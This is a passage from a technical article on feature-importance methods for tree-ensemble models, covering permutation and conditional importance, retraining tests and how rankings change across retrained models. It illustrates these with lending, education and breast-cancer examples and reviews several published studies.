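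To see how forests produce this error, suppose the outcome depends only on x₁, and x₂ is strongly correlated with x₁. No training row combines a high x₁ with a low x₂, but every tree still makes a prediction for that combination. The leaf that covers it must also contain some training rows. In some trees, both features are high in those rows, and in others both are low. The forest averages the trees, so its prediction for that combination depends on x₂ as well as x₁. Shuffling x₂ gives many rows combinations like this one, and x₂ appears important. Neural networks fail differently, because their predictions for combinations without training data vary more from one training run to the next.

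The objection is strongest for people who want to learn about the world from the model. Hooker and colleagues say they are not concerned with a "model audit", in which the analyst only wants to summarise the behaviour of a fixed model. In an audit, reliance should include the response to x₂ in the empty corner, because the model does respond that way. But if no applicant falls in that corner, the response never affects a decision, so a feature can have a high reliance and still matter little in practice.

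*TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether extrapolation has inflated a feature's score. In its simulations, correlated features scored much higher when their values were shuffled across all rows than when the shuffling kept them consistent with the other features. Independent features scored about the same either way. A gap between the two scores doesn't prove bad extrapolation, because a correct linear model also has one, as the next example shows.

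### Shuffling within groups of similar rows

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, attribute the problem to the hypothesis tested by shuffling. Shuffling a feature among all the rows breaks its connection to both the outcome and the other features, so a high score can come from either. In their example, hospitals with more complications also have more deaths because they treat the most severely ill patients. Among equally ill patients, the complication rate no longer helps to predict deaths. To measure what a feature adds beyond the others, one has to shuffle it only among rows where the others have similar values.

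Their method, conditional permutation importance, uses the forest's own splits to find such rows. For each tree:

1. Measure the accuracy on the out-of-bag rows.
2. Take every threshold at which the tree splits one of the other relevant features, and extend it across the whole dataset. Together, the thresholds form a grid.
3. Shuffle feature j only among rows in the same cell of the grid, and measure the accuracy again.
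4. Record the drop in accuracy, and average it over the trees.

In their experiments, the "other relevant features" were those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with feature j.

Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5z plus noise, where each feature has variance 1, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and z is independent of both. In a linear model with the correct coefficients, x₁ and x₂ have a permutation importance of 2 each, and z has 0.5. If we instead draw x₁ from its distribution given x₂, only the part of x₁ that x₂ doesn't predict can vary, and that part has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The conditional importance of x₁ is then 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, and x₂ has the same score by symmetry. The score for z is still 0.5, so z now ranks first even though the model relies on it least.

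Strobl and colleagues tested conditional permutation importance by checking whether its scores matched the coefficients used to generate the data. They simulated twelve features, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with each other. Two of the correlated features (x₁ and x₂) and two independent ones (x₅ and x₆) had coefficients with an absolute value of 5. Ordinary permutation importance scored the correlated pair much higher than the independent pair, while the conditional version scored all four about equally.

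Exact conditioning would not have produced this apparent success. The other three correlated features predict 87% of the variance of x₁, which leaves only 13% to shuffle. For the linear formula behind the data, the conditional importance is therefore about 6.6 for x₁ and 50 for x₅, although their coefficients are the same size. The near-tie probably came from grids so coarse that shuffling within a cell still broke much of the correlation. Strobl and colleagues write that, in theory, conditioning too strictly does no harm, but it does when the aim is to recover the coefficients.

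### When the extra weight is useful

Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, including Strobl, repeated the simulation with larger trees in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010). When each split could choose among three or eight features, the conditional scores of x₅ and x₆ were now higher than those of x₁ and x₂, and they varied a lot between repetitions. Larger trees create finer grids, so one would expect a change in this direction.

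Nicodemus and colleagues also questioned whether the extra weight for correlated features is a bias at all. One of the four correlated features, x₄, had a coefficient of zero, yet its correlation with the outcome was 0.79. For x₅, with a coefficient of −5, the correlation was only −0.36. Someone who could measure only one of them would learn far more about the outcome from x₄. In genetics, nearby markers on a chromosome tend to be correlated, so a cluster of high scores can help to locate the variant that causes a disease. For a small study meant to separate true influences from features that are merely correlated with them, they consider the conditional version more suitable.

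When no feature affected the outcome, ordinary permutation importance gave correlated features almost no advantage. Dividing each score by its standard error favoured those features and made the scores grow with the number of trees, so Nicodemus and colleagues recommend using the scores without dividing them. Conditional permutation importance was so slow that they ran it on 500 rows instead of 2,000.

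Finding similar rows also becomes harder as the number of relevant features grows. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that the cells must then be large enough to contain several rows, so shuffling within them can still require substantial extrapolation. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes an alternative that needs no grid. The analyst trains a second model to predict feature j from the other features, then adds one of that model's prediction errors, chosen at random, to each predicted value. This works if the size and spread of the errors don't depend on the other features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) tests three other ways of keeping the new rows close to the data and finds that they are much better at identifying the variables that generated the outcome.

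All of these conditional scores have the same drawback for a refused applicant. If a lender's table contains both annual and monthly income, neither column adds anything to the other, so both get a conditional importance of zero, even if the model refused the application because of income.

### Leaving a feature out and retraining

Another approach is to delete a feature, train a new model without it, and see how much the error rises. This avoids making predictions for impossible rows. But the error may not rise even if the original model relied heavily on the feature, because the new model can use other features instead. If the original model used only annual income, for example, the new one can use monthly income and predict just as well.

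In the linear example, fitting the model without x₁ raises the coefficient of x₂ from 1 to 1.9 and the squared error by only 0.19.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Rise in error after leaving the feature out | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of two, so they always rank the inputs the same way here. Hooker and Mentch prove this for linear models, and Hooker and colleagues extend it to other models with squared error. Conditional permutation importance and retraining therefore measure the same thing in principle, although only retraining replaces the fitted model.

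The choice of measure also matters on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance. It ranked low when they trained a new forest on data with temperature shuffled, presumably because features such as the season carry much of the same information. Someone choosing features by the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which the second ranking placed higher.

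Hooker and colleagues prefer to replace the feature with values drawn conditionally on the others and then retrain the model, which they call essentially the gold standard. Shuffling the feature and retraining can mislead when the outcome is hard to predict, because adding a meaningless feature sometimes improves a forest. Their preferred method needs a model of how the features depend on each other as well as a new predictive model, which is why they write in their subtitle that there is no free variable importance.

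### Adding noise to one applicant's features

Researchers also use changes to the inputs to test rankings that come from other methods. If a ranking is right, disturbing its top features should change the prediction more than disturbing the features below them. The squared prediction gap, introduced earlier, measures the change for a single case x and a set S of features:

PG²(x, S) = E[(f(x′) − f(x))²]

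Here x′ is x with random noise added to the features in S. The usual way to estimate this is to add noise thousands of times and average the results. Gajewski and colleagues found a way to compute it exactly for tree ensembles.

Each leaf of a tree corresponds to one interval per feature, such as an income above 30,000 and an age below 40. The ensemble's output is the sum of the values of the leaves that the case reaches. Squaring this sum produces products of pairs of leaf values, so the algorithm must compute the probability that the noisy case reaches both leaves in each pair. This happens when every feature falls within both leaves' intervals. The noise is independent for each feature, so the probability is a product with one factor per feature. The algorithm can update one factor at a time by visiting the leaves in a suitable order, and the total work grows with the square of the number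 of nodes.

For example, suppose one tree adds a point to a credit score if income is above 30,000, and another adds one if it is above 40,000. An applicant who earns 35,000 gets one point. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5,000, the applicant has a 16% chance of losing the point and a 16% chance of gaining another. The average change is zero, but the squared prediction gap is 0.32.

Exact calculation mattered mainly for small models. Given the same computing time, ordinary random sampling was off by about 13% for most single trees, but only by 1% to 2% for ensembles of up to 40 trees. Spreading the samples more evenly reduced the error for the ensembles to 0.4% or less.

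Gajewski and colleagues then ranked features by this gap. The first feature is the one with the largest gap, the second is the one that produces the largest gap when disturbed together with the first, and so on. They compared this greedy ranking with path-dependent Shapley values on XGBoost models that predicted wine quality, Californian house prices and the severity of Parkinson's disease. For the larger models, the two methods agreed on the most important feature in only 13% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset and the amount of noise.

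A ranking's score is the average gap over its top feature, its top two, its top three and so on. With noise of 0.3 standard deviations, the greedy ranking scored higher than Shapley values on both wine quality (0.078 vs. 0.051) and Parkinson's disease (11.9 vs. 6.3). It sometimes lost when the noise used to build the ranking was much larger or smaller than the noise used to test it.

The result reversed when they predicted each case with a model trained without that case's top feature. A larger error now means a better choice of feature. For Parkinson's disease, the error was 7.22 for Shapley values and 6.86 for the greedy ranking. Shapley values also did better on the other two datasets. A third test replaced the top features' values with random ones from the data, without retraining the model. It showed no clear difference for wine quality or Parkinson's disease, but favoured the greedy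 ranking for house prices when that ranking used small amounts of noise.

The size of the noise helps explain why the rankings disagree. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1,000 in the credit example, the applicant would almost never cross either threshold, and the gap for income would be practically zero, even though replacing the income with another applicant's could change the score by a point. Small noise shows which features could change a prediction if their values shifted slightly, while Shapley values compare the case with the whole dataset.

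### Revealing features one at a time

Insertion and deletion tests use the expected output when only some features are known, which is the quantity v(S) in the Shapley formula. The insertion score is this output averaged over the steps as features are revealed from the top of the ranking down. A high score means that the top features quickly raise the output. The deletion score is the same average with features revealed from the bottom up. A low score is better because the features that raise the output should come last.

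In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) argue that Shapley values and related scores are unreliable for these tests. Doing well on both tests is closely related to finding a set of features that maximizes the model's output when only those features are known and minimizes it when only the remaining features are known. With N features there are 2^N possible sets, but a Shapley-type method reduces all their outputs to N scores. They prove that for any such method with more than three features, there are two sets that can't be reliably ranked from the scores, and that in the worst case a decision based on the scores is no better than random guessing.

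This result is weaker than it may sound because it concerns the worst case for particular pairs of sets and allows any assignment of outputs to sets, including ones that a trained tree would be unlikely to produce. A second result in the paper, which is more informative about ordinary models, is that a Shapley-type ranking is the best possible for a linear approximation of the model, in which each feature adds a fixed amount. The ranking can therefore fail only to the extent that features interact.

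Suppose a model adds 8 points of risk if an applicant has a bankruptcy, a recent default or both, and 3 points if the applicant rents. For an applicant with all three, compared with one who has none, the Shapley values are 4 for the bankruptcy, 4 for the default and 3 for renting.

| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy, default, renting | 9.0 | 8.3 |
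| Bankruptcy, renting, default | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The Shapley ranking, in the first row, puts the default second, although the default adds nothing once the bankruptcy is known. Moving renting up improves the insertion score but worsens the deletion score. Li and colleagues observed similar conflicts among variants of the Shapley value, where the variant with the best insertion score often didn't have the best deletion score.

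Their method, TreeGrad-Ranker, searches directly for the best set of features. It gives each feature a probability of being known, starting at one half, and repeatedly adjusts these probabilities to improve the objective. A feature's score is its average effect on the objective during this search. On decision trees trained on nine datasets, with 200 cases from each, the method clearly beat on insertion both a greedy search and ten Shapley-type scores, and it was competitive on deletion.

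These tests used the path-dependent version of v(S), which can change with a tree's layout, as in the example of the two trees with identical outputs. The same ranking could therefore pass the test on one tree and fail it on another that makes the same predictions.

### Removing features from a model of students' answers

Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) compared three common feature rankings under the same conditions in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*. They trained XGBoost to predict whether a student would answer the next question correctly, using 13 features such as the problem's difficulty and the student's past accuracy. The data came from two releases of one online tutoring platform's records, with about 2.6 million answers in the 2012 release and 241,000 in the 2009 release. For each ranking, they removed the top features, retrained the model and tested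 it on other students.

The table shows the resulting AUC, which here is the chance that the model gives a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one. With all 13 features, the AUC was 0.777 for 2012 and 0.786 for 2009. A lower AUC means the ranking found features the new model couldn't replace.

| Data | Features removed | TreeSHAP | Gain | Permutation | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
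| 2012 | 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 2012 | 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 2012 | 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 2012 | 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |
| 2009 | 1 | 0.763 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.780 |
| 2009 | 5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| 2009 | 7 | 0.627 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.730 |
| 2009 | 9 | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.598 | 0.710 |

Padi and colleagues also removed two and three features, for twelve comparisons in all. TreeSHAP had the lowest AUC or tied for it in nine, permutation importance in eight and gain in five. They conclude that TreeSHAP is competitive but not uniquely faithful, and that most of the effect comes from using any reasonable ranking instead of a random one.

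Gain's worst result was on the 2009 data, where removing its top-ranked feature reduced performance by only 0.002. The original model may still have relied on that feature, because nine pairs of features in the dataset had correlations of at least 0.4 and the retrained model may have used a correlated feature instead. Correlation may also explain the large gap at seven features in 2012. TreeSHAP ranked skill difficulty eighth, so the model could still use it in place of problem difficulty, which TreeSHAP ranked first.

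An error in an early version of the study shows even more clearly that retraining doesn't test what the fitted model depends on. For each training row, Padi and colleagues had measured the difficulty of a skill as the share of correct answers in all the other rows for that skill. This share is slightly lower if the row's own answer is correct, so the trees could recover the answer from it. The feature received 36% of the total Shapley weight, while the AUC on new students fell to about 0.63. The removal test failed, which led Padi and colleagues to the error. Yet the model may have depended heavily on the feature, as the Shapley values indicated. Because the feature was harmful, there was no reason to expect a model trained without it to do worse.

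### When the ranking and the test use the same operation

The greedy ranking won on the prediction gap, which it was designed to increase, and TreeGrad-Ranker won most clearly on insertion, which is closely related to its objective. In the loan experiment described earlier, marginal Shapley values were bound to win because the test measured exactly the quantity they compute. Such wins show that an algorithm optimises its target well, but they can't show that the target is the right one.

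Someone who wants to know how much a fitted model relies on each feature can calculate that reliance and sort the features by it. The resulting ranking is faithful by definition, so there is little need to compare ranking methods against it. A test is more informative when the ranking comes from a different operation than the one used in the test. TreeSHAP never retrains a model, so its success in the retraining tests is independent evidence that it finds useful features. However, those tests measure which features newly trained models need, so a ranking could pass by identifying those features and still be wrong about the original model.

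A ranking can do worse than another even on a test that uses the same operation that produced it, if the test changes several features together. In the linear example, leaving out one feature at a time puts z first, because removing it raises the error by 0.25, compared with 0.19 for x₁ or x₂. But removing z and x₁ together raises the error by only 0.44, whereas removing x₁ and x₂ raises it by 3.8. The ranking from permutation importance, which puts x₁ and x₂ first, therefore scores better on the retraining test once two features are removed. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features in pairs because a score for a single feature doesn't measure what the pair contributes.

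## How much the weights change between samples and training runs

Retraining a model usually changes its feature weights, even if the features and settings stay the same. If two features swap places in the ranking, the new model may work differently, or the weights may just be imprecise.

### Four sources of change

- The training rows: a new sample can change which of two similar splits looks better, and with it all the splits below.
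- The random seed: it decides which rows and features each tree can use.
- The scoring rows, which the analyst runs through the finished model to compute average Shapley values or permutation importance. Gain has no separate scoring rows, because the library computes it on the training rows.
- Sampling error in the weight itself: permutation importance changes with every random shuffle, even for the same model and rows. TreeSHAP doesn't have this error.

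Scoring the same model on a different sample of rows can reverse a ranking. In the earlier lending example, 2% of applicants had a bankruptcy, and the average size of the Shapley values was 0.39 for bankruptcy and 0.5 for renting. A sample of 200 applicants contains four bankruptcies on average, but about 11% of such samples contain seven or more, enough to rank bankruptcy above renting.

Changing the seed has no effect on XGBoost unless the analyst turns on row or column subsampling. Yasodhara, Asgarian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Trustworthiness of Tree Ensemble Explainability Methods*, gave XGBoost ten equally useful, redundant features. In 30 runs with different seeds, the first column always got all the weight. This changed only when they shuffled the column order.

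Resampling the same dataset changes the training rows less than drawing new data would. Two random 80% subsamples have 80% of their rows in common. The spread of a simple average across such subsamples is only 45% of its spread across entirely new samples of the same size. Feature weights are more complicated than averages, but subsampling probably understates their variation too.

### Measures that can disagree

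Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations compare two whole rankings. If there are no ties, Kendall's is 1 minus twice the share of feature pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders. The top-five overlap counts the features that appear in both top fives. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of one feature's weight across runs, divided by its mean. The flip rate measures how often two particular features swap places.

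Top-five overlap and Spearman's correlation can give opposite impressions of how similar two rankings are. Suppose two rankings of 30 features have the same top five, but the other 25 features are in reverse order. The top-five overlap is perfect, while Spearman's correlation is −0.16. If the rankings instead differ only in that the fifth and sixth features swap places, the correlation is 0.9996, but the overlap is four out of five.

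The coefficient of variation doesn't account for the order of the features. A feature whose weight varies by 10% may keep its rank or often lose it, depending on how close the next feature's weight is.

Caraker and colleagues use two versions of the flip rate. One is the share of models that rank a pair of features in the opposite order from the majority. The other is the share of all pairs of models that rank the two features in opposite orders. If 45 of 50 models rank income above debt and five do the opposite, the flip rate is 10% by the first definition and 18% by the second.

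### Fifty models of the same tumours

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, which has 569 rows and 30 features describing cell nuclei. Each model had 100 trees of depth 6. They ranked the features by average absolute TreeSHAP value on test rows and compared the rankings. Of the 435 pairs of features, 162 (37%) had a flip rate above 10%.

Each run changed both the seed and the split between training and test rows. When Caraker and colleagues changed only the seed, 102 pairs still had flip rates above 10%. They attribute the difference between the two sets of runs to the test rows. But fixing the split also fixed the training rows, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the training rows and the test rows.

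On average, two models disagreed about 36.6 of the 435 pairs, or 8.4%. This corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.83, which many analysts would consider stable. Yet the order of two of the most important features, worst perimeter and worst area, flipped 48% of the time. ("Worst" refers to the largest nuclei in the tissue sample.)

To isolate the effect of the training rows, Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed, turned off XGBoost's row sampling and trained 50 models on different 80% subsamples. Flip rates were above 10% for 45 pairs, compared with 67 when only XGBoost's own sampling varied. The effect of the data was greater only for the most unstable pair (51% against 47%), although they call it comparable or greater. Since the subsamples overlapped so much, new patients might still change the ranking more than new seeds do.

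The Kendall correlations reported for these runs don't match the counts. The average correlation when only the sampling varied was 0.39, which means that two models ordered about 30% of the pairs differently, on average. If only 67 of the 435 pairs had flip rates above 10%, the average disagreement could be at most about 23% by either definition. The counts may leave out some pairs, so I would not rely much on the exact numbers.

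The problem isn't specific to XGBoost. With 50 models each, 183 pairs had flip rates above 10% in LightGBM and 160 in CatBoost.

Permutation importance was much less stable than TreeSHAP, with 396 unstable pairs (91%) compared with 180 (41%). Its random shuffles add error, and it depends on the true outcomes of a fairly small set of test rows. Of the 180 pairs that were unstable under TreeSHAP, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance, but about 164 would be expected by chance because 91% of all pairs were unstable. The overlap is therefore weak evidence for Caraker and colleagues' view that correlated features cause the flips whatever the method. The correlation of 0.46 between the two methods' flip rates is better evidence that the same pairs tend to be unstable under both.

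### Why correlation alone isn't enough

The most strongly correlated features in the tumour data don't have the highest flip rates.

| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

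A model can use one of two correlated features in place of the other with little loss of accuracy. If a new model moves 0.1 of weight from perimeter to area, the difference between their weights changes by 0.2. This reverses their order only if the weights were less than 0.2 apart. Mean area and mean concave points differ too much in importance for such shifts to reverse their order.

Real loan data show the same thing. In a Lending Club dataset of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age has about three times as much weight. Caraker and colleagues found no instability in this pair or in the two other correlated pairs.

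Features with similar weights can also swap ranks without being correlated. Two useless features both have weights near zero, so their order is random. In an experiment with artificial time series, the average flip rate was 9% for features derived from the same signal and 14% for features from signals in different groups. Correlation matters most near the top of a ranking, where it can make large weights vary enough to reverse an order that would otherwise be stable.

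### The signal-to-noise rule

Take the difference between two features' weights in each of many retrained models. Let Δ be the average difference and σ its standard deviation. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of models that reverse the usual order is

flip rate = Φ(−|Δ|/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The ratio |Δ|/σ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Similar weights make Δ small. Correlated features that take weight from each other make σ large, because one weight goes up when the other goes down.

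Across the 50 tumour models, worst perimeter had an average weight of 0.940 and worst area had 0.901, so Δ is 0.039. A σ of 0.15 would be enough to explain the flips. Δ/σ would be 0.039/0.15 = 0.26, and Φ(−0.26) is 0.40, so 40% of models would rank area first. Two models would disagree 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. Fewer than 10% of models would reverse the order only if Δ/σ were above 1.28. With the same σ, Δ would have to be at least 0.19, about five times its actual value.

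Caraker and colleagues checked the rule on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Pairs | Predicted flip rate | Measured flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 674 | 40.1% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 12.7% | 15.1% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Above 3 | 113 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

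The rule works well for ratios above 0.5 but predicts far too many flips below that, where half of the pairs fall. The differences for many of these pairs can't follow a normal distribution. Ties may be one reason. If most of the models use neither feature, both weights are zero in those models and neither order counts.

The ratio and the flip rate agree partly because they summarise the same weights. In the tumour data, the flip rate had a correlation of −0.89 with the ratio multiplied by √M, where M is the number of models. The correlation was −0.56 when random numbers replaced the weights.

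Caraker and colleagues treat the order of two features as stable if this multiplied ratio is at least 1.96. But this test only shows whether the average gap differs from zero, and flips can be common even when it does. With 50 models, a result of 1.96 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.28, and 39% of models would still reverse the order. On the tumour data, the test flagged only 47 pairs, all of them unstable, and missed more than 100 other unstable pairs. A better test would check whether the signal-to-noise ratio itself is above 1.28, but this takes more than a handful of models, because an estimate from five can easily be off by 0.5.

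### A survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets to find out how common unstable rankings are. For each dataset, they changed only the seed between models. Each tree used 80% of the rows and columns, and they computed TreeSHAP values on a fixed set of rows. In 71 datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the 77 datasets (68%), at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10%.

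A single pair of features that flips order is enough to count a dataset as unstable, even if the two rank 40th and 41st. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could flip, which helps explain why the share of unstable datasets was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. The 68% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the most important feature changes.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often miss a pair whose true flip rate is 10%. But the survey can also overcount unstable datasets. A pair passes the 10% threshold if at least three of the 20 models disagree with the rest, and when the true flip rate is 5%, this happens by chance 7.5% of the time. With 30 independent pairs like this, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. Pairs that share features aren't independent, but a dataset with many pairs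 can still easily count as unstable even if none of them has a true flip rate above 10%.

The datasets come mostly from a benchmark collection, which may not represent the data that companies use. When Caraker and colleagues repeated the analysis on eight datasets with three model settings, between 50% and 75% were unstable.

### More rows, fewer features, different methods

Weights tend to be more stable in larger datasets. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) trained random forests on 100 random 80% subsamples of three education datasets and recorded each feature's gain. The table gives the coefficients of variation for the ten highest-weighted features.

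| Dataset | Rows | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Open University courses | 32,593 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Secondary school grades | 649 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| University course grades | 145 | 0.18 to 0.41 |

In the smallest dataset, the student's sex ranked second, with an average weight of 0.073 and a standard deviation of 0.030. Type of scholarship ranked third, with an average of 0.064 and a standard deviation of 0.016. If the two weights vary independently, the signal-to-noise ratio of their difference is 0.26, and their order would be reversed in about 40% of forests. The datasets also differ in their features and in how predictable their outcomes are, so size may not be the only reason for the pattern.

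Even in the largest dataset, the eighth- and ninth-ranked features are nearly tied. Both have an average weight of 0.006, so their order could be almost random, even though their coefficients of variation are below 0.10.

The stability of the weights also depends on the number of rows in the rarer class. In artificial data with two groups of five correlated features, Caraker and colleagues found that 7 of the 20 feature pairs within groups were unstable when the classes were equally common, and 19 were unstable when one class was three times as common as the other. Defaults and fraud usually make up much less than a quarter of cases.

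In an early comparison of gain and Shapley values, Yasodhara and colleagues found that rankings became less stable as the number of features grew. They used 300 rows of artificial data and changed either the seed or the model's settings. With few features, the rankings hardly changed, but with 150, the Spearman correlation between rankings fell to about 0.8 for boosted models. On a dataset of 517 forest fires, changing the settings gave correlations of about 0.9 for Shapley values and 0.6 for gain. Shapley values were usually at least as stable as gain, and their advantage was clearest in XGBoost.

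Yasodhara and colleagues also added noise to each feature, with a standard deviation half that of the feature. On the forest fires data, this lowered the correlation to about 0.5 for Shapley values and 0.2 for gain. However, noise makes a feature less useful, so we should expect a model trained on noisy data to use its features differently.

Some newer methods are designed for stability. *Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) extends MDI+, the regression-based alternative to gain, to single predictions. A feature's local weight is the part of the regression's prediction that comes from that feature's columns.

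The Local MDI+ paper tested stability by training five forests with different seeds on each of twelve datasets. For every row, it counted how many different features appeared in the top 10% of at least one forest's ranking. With 50 features, the count is 5 if all the forests have the same top five and 25 if their top fives never overlap. In a comparison of four methods on forests with at least five rows per leaf, Local MDI+ had an average rank of 1.17, where 1 is the most stable, and TreeSHAP had 2.42. In a comparison of three methods on boosted trees, Local MDI+ averaged 1.17 and TreeSHAP 2.25.

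These ranks don't show how large the differences were. The weights also describe the regression rather than the forest. If the regression misses real differences between the five forests, its weights will vary less than the forests' reliance on their features does.

### Has the model changed, or only the score?

An analyst can check whether differences in feature weights come from scoring or training by keeping each model fixed and computing its weights again with new shuffles or other scoring rows. If the order of two features changes, the weights are too noisy to rank them, and more shuffles or rows will help. If the order stays the same within each model but differs between models, the difference comes from training, and more scoring rows won't help.

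Even when SHAP values rank two features differently in two models, the models may not rely on different features. Caraker and colleagues' sample code calls the SHAP library without background data, so it computes path-dependent values. These can rank features differently for two trees that give the same output for every input. Computing each model's reliance on the two features removes this ambiguity. If the models also differ in which feature they rely on more, they use their inputs differently.

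Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used, and the most common swap was between salary and bonus. Two refusal letters that give these different reasons would both be correct if one model relied mainly on salary and the other on bonus, but at least one would be wrong if both models relied more on the same feature.

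## Whether a ranking can be both faithful and stable, and what averaging achieves

If two equally accurate lending models rely on different features, a ranking that is right for one is wrong for the other. One response is to report how much reliance on each feature varies across all the good models, instead of giving each feature a single number.

### Rashomon sets and model class reliance

The Rashomon set is the set of models that predict about equally well on the same task. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, define the set for small trees. A tree's loss is the share of rows it misclassifies plus a penalty for each leaf. The set contains every tree whose loss is at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible loss, where ε is a tolerance the analyst chooses.

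Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful*, use this set to replace a feature's single importance with a range. This range, which they call model class reliance, runs from the lowest to the highest reliance on the feature among all models in the set. They measure reliance by the rise in error when the feature is redrawn, but a range can be defined the same way for the squared change in output.

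In the earlier linear example, the outcome is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5z plus noise, and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose the noise has variance 1, so the best linear model has a squared error of 1. Suppose also that we accept any linear model with a squared error of up to 1.05.

| Feature redrawn | Reliance of the best model | Lowest among good models | Highest among good models |
|---|---|---|---|
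| x₁ (same for x₂) | 2.00 | 0.47 | 4.58 |
| z | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| x₁ and x₂ together | 7.60 | 5.96 | 9.44 |

The range for x₁ is wide because x₂ can substitute for it. A model with coefficients of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂ has an error of only 1.05. Some good models rely more on z than on x₁, but all good models rely heavily on x₁ and x₂ as a pair. The data therefore largely determine how much a good model relies on the pair, but not how it divides that reliance between the two.

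Computing such ranges is much harder for trees. With only ten features and a depth of four, the set can contain more than a trillion trees. Arslan and colleagues wrote an algorithm that lists the trees from best to worst, so an analyst can stop after the first hundred or the first million. They used it on 29 datasets to test whether a few good trees give the same feature ranking as many. For each feature, they measured how much worse the best trees scored when no tree could use it. They compared the rankings from the single best tree and from the top 100 with the ranking from the top 10,000.

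| Agreement with the top 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Top 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Top-five score of at least 0.8 | 19 of 29 datasets | 26 of 29 |
| Kendall correlation of at least 0.7 | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

The top-five score is probably the share of the five features that appear in both lists. Arslan and colleagues call it a Jaccard index, but two five-feature lists with four features in common would have a Jaccard index of 0.67, and all of their scores are multiples of 0.2.

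The best tree's ranking can be right even though its correlations are low. If the tree doesn't use a feature, forbidding that feature changes nothing, so its importance is zero. A tree of depth four has at most 15 splits, so in a voting dataset with 48 features, most features must be tied at zero. The correlation on that dataset was 0.06 for the best tree and rose to 0.69 with 100 trees.

The size of the set also depends heavily on the tolerance. A tolerance of 16% admits about ten trees in one dataset and more than a million in another. For boosted ensembles, nobody can list all the good models, and retraining with new seeds finds only some of them.

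### The impossibility theorem

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues ask whether one ranking could serve for all the good models. They want it to have three properties:

- Faithful: it orders any two features the way the model's importance scores do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model.
- Complete: it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

Suppose one good model scores income above debt, and another scores debt above income. A complete ranking must put one input above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. Either order contradicts one model's scores, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models. This proof assumes only that two such models exist, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it by computer.

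They show that such models exist when two features are interchangeable in the data, because swapping the features' roles in a good model gives an equally good model with the two scores swapped. Interchangeable features don't have to be correlated, so the problem can arise without correlation, which they present as its cause. If x₁ and x₂ were independent in the linear example, a model with coefficients of 1.15 and 0.85 would have an error of 1.045, and so would the model with those coefficients swapped. Correlation allows much larger differences between good models.

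It is less clear how similar two features must be before their order becomes unreliable in practice. Caraker and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9 and true coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9. They report a flip rate of 48% for this case in one table and zero in another.

The theorem also takes any score as given, so it doesn't show whether the score is any good. A score that numbered the features alphabetically would allow a worthless ranking with all three properties. But the theorem does apply if the score is reliance. In the linear example, one good model has reliances of 4.5 on x₁ and 0.5 on x₂, and another has the reverse.

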